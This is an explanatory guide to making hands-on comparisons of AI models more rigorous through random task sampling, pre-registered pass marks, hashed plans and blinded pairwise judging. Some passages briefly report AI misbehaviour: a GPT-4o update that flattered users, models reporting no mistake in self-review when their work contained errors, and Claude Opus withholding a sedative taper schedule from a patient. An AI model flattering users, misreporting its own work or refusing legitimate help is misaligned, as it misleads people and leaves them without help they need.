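# Structured protocols for hands-on testing of AI models

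## How people test models by hand, and three ways it misleads

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request, or prompt. Developers usually compare models by benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that yields a score for each model. People who have to choose a model for their own work often pick a few tasks they know well, give them to the model, read the replies and form an opinion. This is a hands-on test, popularly called vibe-testing, and the person who does it and reports on it is the tester.

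A hands-on test takes little effort and addresses the tester's own question. But it is hard for others to check, because the prompts, the replies and the standard of judgement usually stay in a chat window or in the tester's head. Structured protocols are procedures meant to fix that, for instance by choosing the prompts in advance or hiding the models' names. They all limit the tester's freedom, so it helps to know how testers use that freedom now.

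### What testers do

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 volunteers. Of these, 82% said they had vibe-tested a model, 4% said they had not, and the rest were unsure. Among those who answered a later question, 86% had used a model that felt significantly better or worse than its published scores. These figures don't represent the general public, because the researchers recruited through posts on X and Reddit aimed at technical people, 47% of respondents called themselves AI experts, and 92% used AI tools daily. The survey also defined vibe-testing broadly enough to include things people do without noticing, which made it easy to answer "yes".

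The replies about method are more useful. Two multiple-choice questions, one on what people do in a hands-on test and one on what benchmarks measure badly, line up closely:

| Quality | Respondents who probe it, and how | Respondents who think benchmarks measure it badly |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with one's own work | 74%, by trying tasks from their own workflow | 61% |
| Tone and style | 49%, by checking tone, style or personality | 41% |
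| Handling of ambiguity | 45%, by giving vague instructions | 34% |
| Stability | 39%, by running the same prompt again | 32% |

Some of the match may come from the questionnaire, since both questions offered similar ready-made options. Still, it is a plausible explanation for why people who know the scores keep testing by hand.

For a view of whole tests, Itzhak and colleagues collected 40 public comparison reports: 20 YouTube reviews, 10 Reddit threads, and 10 blog posts or news articles. To qualify, a report had to name a specific model, describe at least one concrete prompt or task, and pass a judgement in words. The researchers searched for model names together with phrases such as "feels" and "I prefer", and they picked for variety, so the corpus shows the forms that hands-on testing takes and tells us nothing about how common each form is. Two language models pulled out the individual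 tests and proposed labels, which the researchers then corrected. (They chose those two models, they note, by vibe-testing.)

The researchers concluded from this work that people adapt both what they ask and how they judge the reply. They list seven ways in which prompts vary, including how much real-world context the tester supplies and how much the tester deliberately leaves unsaid. They also list eleven criteria for judging replies, from correctness and clarity to "friction", meaning that the model gets in the way of what the user is trying to do. In one of their examples, a reviewer wants an explanation built on cooking, for a reader with no technical background, and judges two models' replies by how clear, methodical and accessible they are. Someone else could give the same models the same prompt, find both replies correct and prefer a different one from the reviewer. In a coding experiment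 by the same researchers, tailoring both prompts and criteria to a particular kind of user could change which model came out ahead.

Some testers keep favourite prompts. Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, asks every image and video model for an otter on a plane, and he mentions that Simon Willison asks every model for a pelican on a bike. Mollick watches for errors, answers that look like every other model's, and recurring themes. In the survey, 18% always used one "golden prompt", while 51% improvised each time. Interviews in *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) suggest that product teams also rely on such "vibe checks".

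### What a score leaves out

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update did well in automated evaluations and in an A/B test with a small number of users, but some of the company's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the positive test results and released the update, then began to withdraw it three days later.

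Some testers were bothered by a change in tone and style, but none had identified the problem as sycophancy. This is also a single case, and we know about it because the unease turned out to be justified. Companies do not publish post-mortems of launches that felt slightly off and went fine, so we can't tell from this episode how often such unease justifies stopping a release. It is still a clear example of hands-on testers noticing something that every available metric had missed.

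GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, is a more recent instance. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that it could solve extremely hard problems but had great trouble working out what the user wanted, and that feedback was mostly negative despite its very high measured ability. This is one writer's reading of the reactions, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the launch that the company had more work to do on making the new models nice to work with.

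These complaints are about workflow fit, ambiguity and tone. A protocol that turned hands-on testing into a small benchmark would miss them, and catching them is most of the reason to test by hand.

### Four choices and what distorts them

Suppose a grants office must choose between assistants A and B to summarise the applications it receives. Its tester tries a few prompts on each, with the assistants' names visible, and prefers A.

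That preference may well be right, but the tester reached it by choosing what to ask, what to look at, what to write down and what to count, probably without noticing most of these decisions. Selection, expectation effects and small samples can distort each of these choices. Selection is distortion from which tasks, replies or incidents the tester happens to try, remember or report. An expectation effect is a change in judgement caused by what the tester believes about the model beforehand. Small samples mislead because a model's replies are partly a matter of chance. The same prompt can bring a different reply each time, so a few replies can make a model look better or worse than it is.

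Selection is easiest to see in the prompts the tester chooses. The applications that come to mind tend to be recent, clearly written, or ones the tester has already summarised and can check quickly. The tester tends to leave out the scanned form with half its budget missing, although A and B may differ most on forms like that. A tester who has worked with A for months will also have learned to word prompts in ways that suit A. And a few prompts can cover only a few kinds of application, however well the tester picks them.

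Expectations also affect how people prompt a model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 paid participants worked with one of six models on three tasks: prompting for an image, drafting a message for a job application, and inventing funny acronyms. Each participant first read a page introducing the model. A third read an accurate description, a third read about a stronger model than the one they got, and a third read about a weaker one. On the acronym task, participants who expected a strong model sent more, shorter messages and handed in work closer to the model's own wording. Those who expected a weak model wrote longer messages and collaborated more. The pattern was weak on the other two tasks, and since the acronyms always came last, the researchers could not separate the effect of an open-ended task from the effect of time spent. Still,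 a tester who has heard that model B is second-rate may well prompt it differently, and then blame B for the difference in the replies.

Testers' expectations also affect what they see in a reply, and here the evidence is stronger. Before using a model, participants in Morabito and colleagues' study rated the intelligence of an oversold model at 5.46 on a seven-point scale, against 4.79 for an undersold one. Completing three tasks narrowed the gap but did not close it. The quality of the finished work rose with the model's real strength, and the description had no detectable effect on it. On two separate scales of opinion, the quality of the work barely predicted how each participant's opinion changed (standardised coefficients of −0.01 and 0.11, where 0 means no relation). Whether the model had met the participant's expectations predicted it much better (0.47 and 0.50).

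The first pair of figures calls for some caution because GPT-5 scored the finished work, and its scores agreed only loosely with those of human raters, about as loosely as the raters agreed with each other. Noise in the scores would hide part of any real link between quality and opinion, though the scores did distinguish strong models from weak ones. Older work is consistent with the figures. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) found that telling people a system would adapt to them raised their expectations, and that those expectations largely persisted after they used it, but that there was no direct effect on how well they performed.

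Selection also affects how testers read outputs. They can see layout, length and tone at a glance, but a summary that omits an applicant's other funding reads just as smoothly as one that mentions it. Luck matters too, because a tester normally looks at one output per prompt, though how much it matters depends heavily on the task. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) reports that, over ten runs of each of 270 short questions about online safety, five models gave consistent answers to between 90% and 97% of them. Even there, two replies from Claude 4.7 on whether HTTPS makes a website safe both scored 9 or above for quality but contradicted each other about what HTTPS guarantees.

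Open-ended summaries are much less steady. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 1,000 records of customer feedback, asked for the main themes, and repeated each question ten times. On average, only about a quarter of the themes matched between any two runs, even with the steadiest of three sets of instructions. Software matched the themes by name, so part of the mismatch may be wording. The researchers stress that they measured stability, not correctness, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time. Summarising one grant application probably falls somewhere between these two cases, though this is a guess that the grants office could check by rerunning a prompt. In data-science work, *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) reports unstable behaviour that a single run misses but that appears when each prompt is repeated about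 100 times.

People testing a model by hand usually write down striking failures and successes but not the ordinary replies in between. A reader of their notes then can't tell whether an invented deadline turned up once in three summaries or once in sixty. Testers' beliefs about the models also affect their wording, so they may record the same mistake as a glitch if model A made it and as typical if model B did. Public reports are more selective still, because reviewers need a story. The titles in the corpus of Itzhak and colleagues include promises of "The REAL Winner" and "Shocking Results", and a video that found two models about the same would presumably be harder to promote this way.

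Testers often make the last choice, what to count, after reading the replies, so their preferences can affect the verdict. If A wrote more pleasantly and B got more of the budgets right, the verdict depends on whether tone or budgets matter more, and a tester who already likes A has a reason to choose tone. The tester may also decide that a prompt on which A did badly was not a fair test, or settle near-ties in A's favour. With only a few replies, one such decision is enough to reverse the result. This doesn't require dishonesty, because it is easy to switch between reasonable criteria. Respondents to the survey named correctness (92%), clarity (59%) and workflow fit (41%) among the things that matter most to them in a reply.

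### Exploring and confirming

Statisticians have long distinguished exploratory research, which looks through data freely to find patterns and suggest hypotheses, from confirmatory research, which starts from a hypothesis that determines what data to collect and how to analyse them. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) explains that exploration can use any data and cannot sensibly follow a complete plan, while confirmation often needs new data. In hands-on testing, exploratory tests should look for hypotheses, and confirmatory tests should check a hypothesis the tester stated beforehand, using prompts and replies that had no part in suggesting it.

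Patterns found in a few prompts need checking on fresh data because they can easily arise by chance. Suppose a tester compares two equally good models on five prompts, judging ten qualities such as clarity, tone and accuracy, and each comparison is a fair coin toss without ties. The chance that either model wins all five comparisons on a given quality is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16. If the qualities are independent, the chance that this happens on at least one of the ten is 1 − (15/16)¹⁰, or about 48%. Nearly half the time, the tester would find a false pattern such as "A is always clearer". Real qualities overlap, so the true figure would be somewhat lower.

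The tester chose clarity because A won on it in the first five prompts, so those prompts would support the claim that A is clearer even if it were false. Five new prompts can test the claim. If the tester predicts beforehand that A will be clearer on all five, and the models are equally clear, the prediction comes true 1 time in 32.

Exploration is no less valuable than confirmatory testing. A tester who had to name every quality in advance would have been unlikely to notice that GPT-4o had begun to flatter people. *Position* (2024), a paper on empirical research in machine learning, argues that the field needs both kinds of work, and that much of what it now publishes mixes exploration with tests that are only supposedly confirmatory. The tester in the grants office has so far only explored. "A writes better summaries than B" is a reasonable hypothesis to draw from that work, but it is still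 too vague to test because it doesn't specify which applications, what counts as better, or how many summaries would be enough.

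## Fixing the prompts and pass marks before the test

The grants office can make its hypothesis about A and B specific enough to test by pre-registering it. This means recording the prompts, the criteria and the planned analysis before anyone sees a result, in a dated document that nobody can quietly change. A page or two is enough for a choice between two assistants.

### Sampling the tasks

The plan starts with a list of real work. In this example, whose details and numbers are invented, the grants office lists all 240 applications from past rounds, including bad scans and tedious ones. It then picks 30 at random, for instance with a spreadsheet's random-number function, and records how it did so.

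Random sampling keeps the tester's preferences from affecting which applications are chosen, but the sample can still miss a group by chance. Suppose 24 of the 240 are scans with pages missing. A sample of 30 will contain three of them on average, but about 3% of the time it will contain none. The office can prevent this by sampling the two groups separately, taking 3 from the 24 scans and 27 from the other 216 applications. Rarer cases that matter to the office should be added by hand and reported separately. If only two applications are in Welsh, for example, a random sample of 30 will miss both about 77% of the time.

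Somebody has to write an instruction to go with an application before it can serve as a prompt. The coding experiment by Itzhak and colleagues suggests how much the wording can matter. They took 100 problems from each of two public sets of short programming exercises, MBPP+ and HumanEval+, and invented four users with different levels of skill. The models received each problem in its original wording, in a version that a language model had rewritten to suit the user, and in a control version with neutral changes, such as an added "Perform the following task:". If only one of two replies passed the exercise's tests, it won. Otherwise, language models judged which reply suited the user better, giving more weight to the qualities that user preferred.

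The table gives the share of MBPP+ problems on which GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model.

| Prompt wording | Beginner | Intermediate learner | AI researcher | Advanced developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Personalised | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Control | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.93 |

For the beginner, GPT-5.1 lost almost every comparison on the original prompts and won about three quarters on the personalised ones. The control prompts changed the results little, so rewording alone does not explain the swing. The original prompts, in the top row, are the same for all four users, so the gap there between 0.03 and 0.91 comes from the criteria. The researchers read the replies and found that GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B gave long ones in the style of a tutor.

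The exact figures are somewhat doubtful because all the judges were language models, and for this pair two of the three were the contestants. GPT-5.1 also did the rewriting, although the trends were mostly similar when another model did it. Six graduate students checked some of the judgements, but for other pairs of models, and only eight of their comparisons used personalised prompts, too few to draw conclusions from. Personalising doesn't always matter so much either. Between two sizes of Qwen3, the beginner's win rate was 0.54 with either wording. Still, the office can't assume that a reasonable-looking prompt is neutral.

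The office should therefore use the instruction its staff will use in practice. If the tester has spent months refining prompts for A, the office can tune prompts for B just as much, on applications outside the 30, or start both from one plain instruction. These options test slightly different things, so the plan should record which one the office chose.

### Writing the pass marks and naming the judge

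A pass mark is a condition that a reply must meet, worded so that two people would usually agree on whether it does. "States the sum requested, the end date and every other source of funding in the application, and contains no figure that the application lacks" comes much closer to this than "a good summary". Tone and usefulness are harder to define, but the office should still assess them. It can ask whether a summary could go to the funding panel without editing, and accept that the answer will be a judgement.

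Even a strict pass mark leaves room for argument. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader that within three years image generators would correctly draw scenes that the best of them then got wrong. They fixed five prompts, including one for a stained-glass woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. A generator would get ten attempts at each prompt, and Alexander would win if at least one image had every detail right on at least three of the five. Three months later he declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, using images from Google's Imagen with robots in place of the people. Many readers thought some details were still wrong, and he withdrew the claim. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) he reported that the image generator in GPT-4o had met the terms.

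The prompts and the required count never changed, so the dispute was over what the pictures showed and whether a substitution was allowed. The office can prevent some disputes like this by writing two or three near misses into the plan, with a ruling on each, and by naming the judge and someone to settle disagreements. Ideally the judge is someone who will have to use the summaries and doesn't know which assistant wrote them.

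If a language model does the judging, the choice of judge can change which tested model ranks worst. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether six models leave out more when a patient asks about a clinical problem than when a doctor does. When Claude Opus 4.6 scored the omissions on a scale from 0 to 4, Opus itself had the largest gap between patient and doctor, at 0.65. When Gemini 3 Flash was the judge, Llama 4 had the largest gap, at 0.83, and the gap for Opus was 0.06. The two judges followed different procedures and scored partly different replies, so the choice of judge may not account for all of the difference.

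Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, used two judges from different companies and decided in advance that a person would settle every disputed case if the judges disagreed on more than 25% of replies. Zhang also had the models review their own work. In at least two thirds of the trials that contained a mistake, the model reported none, which is a good reason not to let an assistant grade itself.

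### Versions, settings and a point to stop

"Assistant A" is a product name, and the model behind it can change overnight. Zhang's program checked the version name returned with every reply against the one in the plan, and stopped if they differed. Someone using an ordinary chat window usually can't do that. The office can instead note the model name in the menu, the subscription and the dates, and run A and B on the same days.

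The plan also lists the settings, such as web access, memory of earlier chats, maximum reply length and, where the office can control it, temperature, which governs how much randomness goes into a reply. A fresh chat for each application keeps one summary from influencing the next. Settings that seem minor can distort the results. When Gringras capped replies at 2,048 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, GPT-5.2 returned no text in 86 of 600 replies, and 85 of those had used up the whole allowance. The office can check for such problems in a short trial on applications outside the sample, and change the settings before it fixes the plan.

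The plan should also state how to count an empty or broken reply. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) offer a template for such plans in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. They rerun an invalid reply once with the same settings, drop it if it fails again, and discard a model if more than half of its replies are invalid. A grants office should probably count an empty reply as a failure instead of dropping it, because if B returns nothing, somebody still has to write the summary. This decision can reverse a result. When Gringras gave GPT-5.2's empty replies the worst score, the model seemed to leave out more for doctors than for patients, with a gap of −0.52. Without the empty replies, the gap was +0.41.

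The number of draws, meaning replies generated per prompt, has to be the same for both assistants. The section on small numbers of trials covers how many prompts and draws are enough, but the office must fix both numbers before the test and stop when it reaches them. If A and B are equally good, so that each of the 30 applications is a fair coin toss between them, A will be ahead at some point about 86% of the time. A tester who can stop whenever the answer looks clear can therefore usually find a moment when the favourite is winning.

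The last entry is what the office will do with each possible outcome, including a narrow lead. In *Strangers to Themselves*, a study of whether language models can predict their own behaviour, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) wrote down the expected size of each effect and the wording they would fall back on if a claim failed. The office might write, "If the assistants differ by less than the margin above, we report no difference and choose on price."

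### Freezing the plan and reporting what happened

To freeze the plan, the office can compute its hash, a short string that a program derives from a file's contents. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing a single comma produces a completely different string. If the office emails the hash to an outside colleague, the colleague can later confirm that the file hasn't changed, without seeing the prompts until then.

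Zhang put a SHA-256 hash in the plan and marked the version in git, a program that keeps a history of changes to files. An automatic check then rejected any edit that didn't match the hash. This makes it hard to change the plan unnoticed, but the owner of a git history can rewrite it, so a date recorded by a third party is better evidence. Thomas and colleagues registered their plan with AsPredicted and Gringras with OSF, two public services that date research plans.

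The office then runs every planned test and reports every result, including the applications on which both assistants failed. It also lists each departure from the plan, such as a sampled application that turned out to be a duplicate. The report should show pass or fail on each criterion alongside the overall verdict, as Zhang's results do. Zhang asked three models to work out the laws of imaginary worlds from everyday descriptions, restate them and predict new events. A trial passed only if every stage did. Six of 15 trials passed in a world where force sets speed rather than acceleration, six passed in a world that followed Aristotle's physics, and none passed in a world where every measurable quantity decays by 1% a second.

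Those totals alone would leave out most of what a hands-on tester wants to know. In the first of those worlds, GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five trials but failed three because its list of rules was bloated or disorganised. Gemini 3.1 Pro reverted to ordinary physics at the first stage in four of its five. Because each criterion is marked separately, a reader who doesn't care about tidy rules can discount that one.

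### What registration has changed

The best evidence that registration changes published results comes from medicine. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 did. Other changes between the two periods may explain part of the drop. For example, as standard treatment improves, a new drug has less room to do better. But a fall from 57% to 8% is very large, and is what we would expect if researchers had previously been free to choose which outcome to feature.

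In tests of language models, unlike in most drug trials, a tester can see the results before registering the pass marks. They could run all 30 applications through both assistants on Monday, see where A does well, and on Tuesday register pass marks that suit A, with a valid hash.

Thomas and colleagues designed their method to address this weakness. The researcher registers a plan and commits to running it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so nobody can have tried the model beforehand. The team tested the method on two questions with known answers. In the first, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by a human or an AI, and presumably humans wrote them all. In the second, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories, which was the later day about half the time. The team tried eleven combinations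 of prompt and settings, and counted a false result whenever a model called at least 3% of the reviews AI-generated or picked the later day in at least 53% of pairs.

The researchers registered their plan on 25 March 2026. The study covers 14 models that came out before that date and six that came out later. Across all 20, 17 of 23 false results on the reviews disappeared when the same combination ran on the next model, as did 32 of 44 on the diaries. The registered test used the first new model, xAI's Grok 4.20. Seven combinations had given a false result on the model just before it, and six of those gave no false result on Grok 4.20.

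Seven cases is a small sample, and the threshold for the diaries is loose. Tossing a coin for each of the 100 pairs would reach 53 or more about 31% of the time. If runs were independent, about 69% of false results would vanish on any second run by chance alone, close to the 73% that Thomas and colleagues observed. So the diary figures may mainly show that fresh outputs expose lucky results, whether or not the model is new. Either way, the tester gains by committing to a test on outputs that don't exist yet.

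An office choosing between two existing assistants can't wait for a third, but it can apply the same idea to its tasks by including applications that haven't arrived yet, since nobody can have tried those on A. If the plan is to add the next ten applications to the 30 old ones and report the results for both groups, the office can rely less on the tester's honesty.

Holding back data is another way to get fresh evidence. Blandfort and Pawar developed their claims on one part of their data, wrote the claims down, and then scored the remaining part once. Of 13 outcomes they had specified, nine came out as written, one held partly and three failed. One failure involved a method of predicting a model's behaviour from how it acts in made-up scenarios. In the first part of the data, the method's correlation rose by 0.22 when the program writing the scenarios was given the real test questions. In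 the held-back part, the change was −0.01. Without the held-back data, the researchers could have published the gain as a finding.

Registration doesn't guarantee that anyone follows the plan. Gringras registered eight hypotheses and published a table of departures from the plan, some of them substantial:

| What the plan said | What happened |
|---|---|
| Keep pilot data out of the analysis | 540 of the 785 main scores came from a pilot run |
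| Score all 3,600 replies with the main method | The main method scored 245 of them |
| Give the models no standing instruction | The models received "You are a helpful AI assistant." |
| Test the first hypothesis on scenario averages, without empty replies | The test used single replies and gave empty ones the worst score |
| Check the main scores against physicians' scores, and revise the method if they agreed poorly | The check did not take place |

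The first and last rows matter most, because the main results rest largely on pilot data scored by a method that physicians barely checked. The registration prevented none of this, but it gave readers the original plan to compare with the paper. This let Gringras report that under the original plan, five of the six models, rather than all six, met the first hypothesis, that models leave out important information.

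### Three objections

A frozen criterion can be a bad one. *IatroBench* contains a clear example in the rules that its Gemini judge followed. If a reply offered at least one concrete way forward, the judge could not give it more than 1 out of 4 for omission. In one scenario a patient has ten days of a sedative left and no doctor willing to prescribe more, and stopping suddenly could cause seizures. Claude Opus refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose and suggested other places to seek a prescription. When the same case came from a psychiatrist, it gave a schedule. The Gemini judge scored all ten replies as 0, meaning no harm from omission. Two physicians who applied the same rules to a sample of replies largely agreed with the judge, so a more careful judge would not have helped. (Whether a model should give a patient such a schedule is itself debatable.)

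The remedy is to try out the pass marks on a few applications outside the sample, ideally with a second person marking, before freezing anything. Some flaws will still appear only later, because judges often discover what they care about by reading replies, as the section on coding failure notes explains. The office can then follow Zhang's rule of leaving the old plan unchanged, writing a new version with its own date and hash, and stating which results belong to which version. If the office has kept all the replies, rescoring them takes little work. But a new criterion that came from reading those replies must be tested on new applications before it can count as confirmed.

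Published prompts can also end up in training data. Alexander's five prompts were on a popular blog for three years before the bet ended, and Simon Willison's prompt for a pelican on a bike is well known. A model that does well on such a prompt may have seen it, or many attempts at it, during training. Publishing only the hash until the test is over solves this for a single test. For repeated tests the office needs a private reserve, so when a new model appears it can draw another 30 applications from the 210 it didn't sample. Grant applications are confidential and unlikely to end up on the web, though the office should check whether either assistant's provider trains on what users type in.

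One objection to a fixed list of prompts is that testers can't follow up on a surprise, as hands-on testing is meant to let them do. Gringras's plan sensibly excluded empty replies from the main analysis, since they don't show how much a model tells patients when it does answer. But in the paired scenarios, GPT-5.2 returned no text for 73 of 220 questions from doctors and for none of the 220 from patients. Gringras reported this outside the registered analysis, and it is one of the paper's most practical findings, because a hospital choosing a model for its doctors would want to know it first.

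The office can allow for this by planning a separate exploratory part. After running the 30 applications, the tester spends an afternoon using both assistants freely, follows up anything odd, and writes it up under its own heading. If the tester notices that A keeps leaving out the names of partner organisations, the office reports this as an observation, adds a pass mark for it to a new plan, and samples fresh applications from the reserve to check whether the pattern holds.

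## Comparing replies without knowing which model wrote them

Under the office's plan, the judge doesn't know which assistant wrote which summary, a practice researchers call blinding. This counters expectation effects, because a judge who likes A can't favour A's summaries without knowing which ones they are. Usually the judge compares two replies to the same prompt side by side and records which is better, or a tie. This is easier than marking each summary out of ten, since nobody has to score consistently across 30 applications.

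### The procedure

The office already has its applications, its instruction and its criteria. The comparison then takes six steps:

1. Generate every reply before judging any, and save the originals unedited. The judge should not watch the replies appear, because speed alone can give a model away.
2. Make a copy for judging and strip out whatever identifies the model, such as product names, greetings, closing offers of more help, file names and unusual symbols. Write the rules down and apply the same ones to both assistants. Don't ask a language model to do the tidying, because it may change the content as well.
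3. For each application, choose at random which reply goes on the left. Shuffle the order of the applications too, and save a record of what went where in a separate file, the key.
4. For each pair, record left, right or tie on every criterion, with a short reason such as "right leaves out the council grant".
5. When every verdict is in, lock them, for instance by sending a colleague the file or its hash.
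6. Open the key and count.

Randomising the sides protects against a habit of preferring whichever reply comes first. But separate coin flips would put A on the same side for at least 20 of the 30 applications about 10% of the time. Shuffling a list of 15 lefts and 15 rights avoids this.

The judge needs the option of a tie because forcing a choice between two equally good summaries adds random noise to the results. A tired judge may call too many ties, so a tie should require a written reason too.

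Someone working alone can do most of this with a short script. It reads the saved replies, applies the stripping rules, assigns the sides, writes out numbered pairs and puts the key in a file that the tester leaves closed. It can also withhold the results until every verdict is filled in. Collecting the replies is the weak point, because a tester who copies them out of a chat window sees which model wrote each one. If both assistants accept requests from a program, the script can send the prompts too. Otherwise a colleague should do the copying, and can also toss the coins and keep the key. Clinical trials divide the work in the same way. In *Dual‐Wavelength Laser Therapy for Painful Diabetic Peripheral Neuropathy*, one employee of the sponsor held the key that linked group labels to real or sham devices until the analysis was complete.

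### Checking the judge and the blinding

The office adds six same-model pairs to its 30 real pairs, for a total of 36. In a same-model pair, both summaries come from the same assistant, but the judge isn't told this. A writes three of these pairs and B writes the other three. They use six extra applications from the reserve, so the judge never reads the same application twice. If an application and its two summaries take ten minutes to read and judge, the whole job takes six hours.

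The judge should know that some pairs contain two replies from the same model, but not which pairs. A preference within a same-model pair can't reflect a difference between A and B. It may still be right, because two replies from one model can differ, and one may have left out a deadline. Same-model pairs therefore measure the combined effect of random variation in the replies and inconsistency in the judge. To check the judge's consistency alone, the office can show a few of the pairs that compare A with B again a week later, with the sides swapped.

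If the judge names a winner about as often in same-model pairs as in real ones, a win in a single pair means little, and only a lopsided split between A and B would count for much. The next section covers how lopsided it has to be. Six same-model pairs can reveal only a strong habit of naming winners, because a judge who would name one in a fifth of such pairs would still call all six ties about 26% of the time.

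The office should also check whether the blinding held. Medical researchers often skip this step, and *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* notes that most trials never measure the quality of their blinding at all. Once the verdicts are locked, the judge can go back through the 30 real pairs and guess which summary is A's, with "don't know" as an allowed answer. Guessing earlier would train the judge to look for clues. The index is the number of correct guesses minus the number of wrong ones, divided by all judgements. Suppose the judge is right on 14 pairs, wrong on 6 and doesn't know on 10:

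(14 − 6) / 30 = 0.27

An index of 0 means the guesses are no better than chance, 1 means they are always right, and −1 means they are always wrong. The sum excludes same-model pairs because they have no right answer.

Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, call this measure the Bang index and give two rough limits for successful blinding. The index should lie within 0.2 of zero on a strict view, or within 0.3 on a looser one. They also warn against relying too much on such cut-offs. The office's 0.27, for example, falls between the two limits, and with only 30 guesses its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.54, so the office can't tell whether the judge was guessing blindly or could often recognise A.

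Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reanalysed a 2023 trial in which cardiologists received first readings made either by an AI system or by sonographers, the staff who take ultrasound scans. When the AI had made the reading, the cardiologists guessed the source correctly 557 times and wrongly 427 times, and said they didn't know 756 times. This gives a blinding index of 0.07, so the blinding worked well.

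The index can be high even when nothing gave the model away. Suppose the judge believes A is the better assistant and guesses that A wrote the better summary in each pair. If A writes the better summary two thirds of the time, the guesses will be right two thirds of the time and the index will be 0.33. Participants in the laser trial were asked for the reason behind each guess, and the office should ask its judges too. A reason such as "it puts the budget in a table" would suggest that the formatting revealed the model, while "it's the better one" would not.

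When a test shows replies one at a time, the judge may make the same guess about all of them. In an acupuncture trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues discuss, all 42 patients who received real acupuncture guessed correctly, which gives a blinding index of 1. But 19 of the 21 who received the sham thought theirs was real, which gives −0.81. Nearly everyone believed they had the real treatment, so their beliefs could hardly explain a difference between the groups. Anyone judging single replies should therefore calculate the index for each model separately and consider both figures.

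### A large comparison with expert judges

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of comparison on a large scale at OpenAI. They recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, to write tasks based on their own work. The tasks took about seven hours on average, and each came with a human expert's finished work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The published results cover 220 of the 1,320 tasks.

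Seven models did the same tasks. Other experts from the relevant occupation then received the request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, ranked the pieces and explained their choices in detail. The researchers drew three replies per task from each model and had three experts grade each reply, making nine comparisons per task and 1,980 in total for each model. Comparisons took over an hour on average.

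Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as or better than the human's. OpenAI ran the test, so a competitor's model coming first is some reassurance about favouritism. But this figure counts ties as successes for the model. If a model tied with the human experts on every task, both would score 100% by this measure. The grants office has no reason to treat either assistant as the standard, so it should report wins, ties and losses separately.

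The experts often disagreed. Agreement between two graders averaged 71%, with the same verdict scored as 1, opposite preferences as 0, and a tie called by only one of them as 0.5. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Two graders who each preferred the human's work on a random 60% of comparisons, with no ties, would agree 52% of the time. The researchers also had new experts review GPT-5 work that had lost to the human's, and they preferred GPT-5's version in about 23% of their ratings. A grants office with one judge can expect a colleague to reverse some of that judge's verdicts too, and having a second person judge even ten of the pairs would show roughly how many.

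The written reasons suggested a fix that a count of wins alone would not have. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained black squares. The researchers wrote a general prompt telling the model to inspect images of its files, which removed the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points.

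Unlike the office's test, GDPval used prompts that spelled out nearly everything the model needed, and GPT-5 did worse in a side experiment that cut them to 42% of their original length. The experts also saw only the finished work and never used the models, so their verdicts don't reflect how much back-and-forth a model needs. OpenAI has since built a second version, GDPval v2, around longer projects. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also from OpenAI, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on v2 by 6.2 percentage points. But v2 is an internal benchmark, so outsiders can't examine its tasks as they can the original's 220 open ones.

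### What gives a model away

Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left style and content alone, and they admit that the experts may still have recognised some models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. The office's stripping rules would remove Grok's name and could remove the dashes, but phrasing is much harder to remove. A tester who has used A every day for months may recognise its summaries by how they open, and one who knows that B always miscounts partner organisations may recognise B by that mistake.

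A reply's length can also reveal which model wrote it, and can sway a judge even when it doesn't. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had language models rank eight answers to each of 620 questions from doctors. Among answers by the same model, one twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. Longer answers may contain more useful detail, and human judges may respond differently to length. The office can reduce the problem by putting a word limit in the instruction, which a funding panel would probably want anyway. If B keeps ignoring the limit, the office learns that B is poor at following length instructions.

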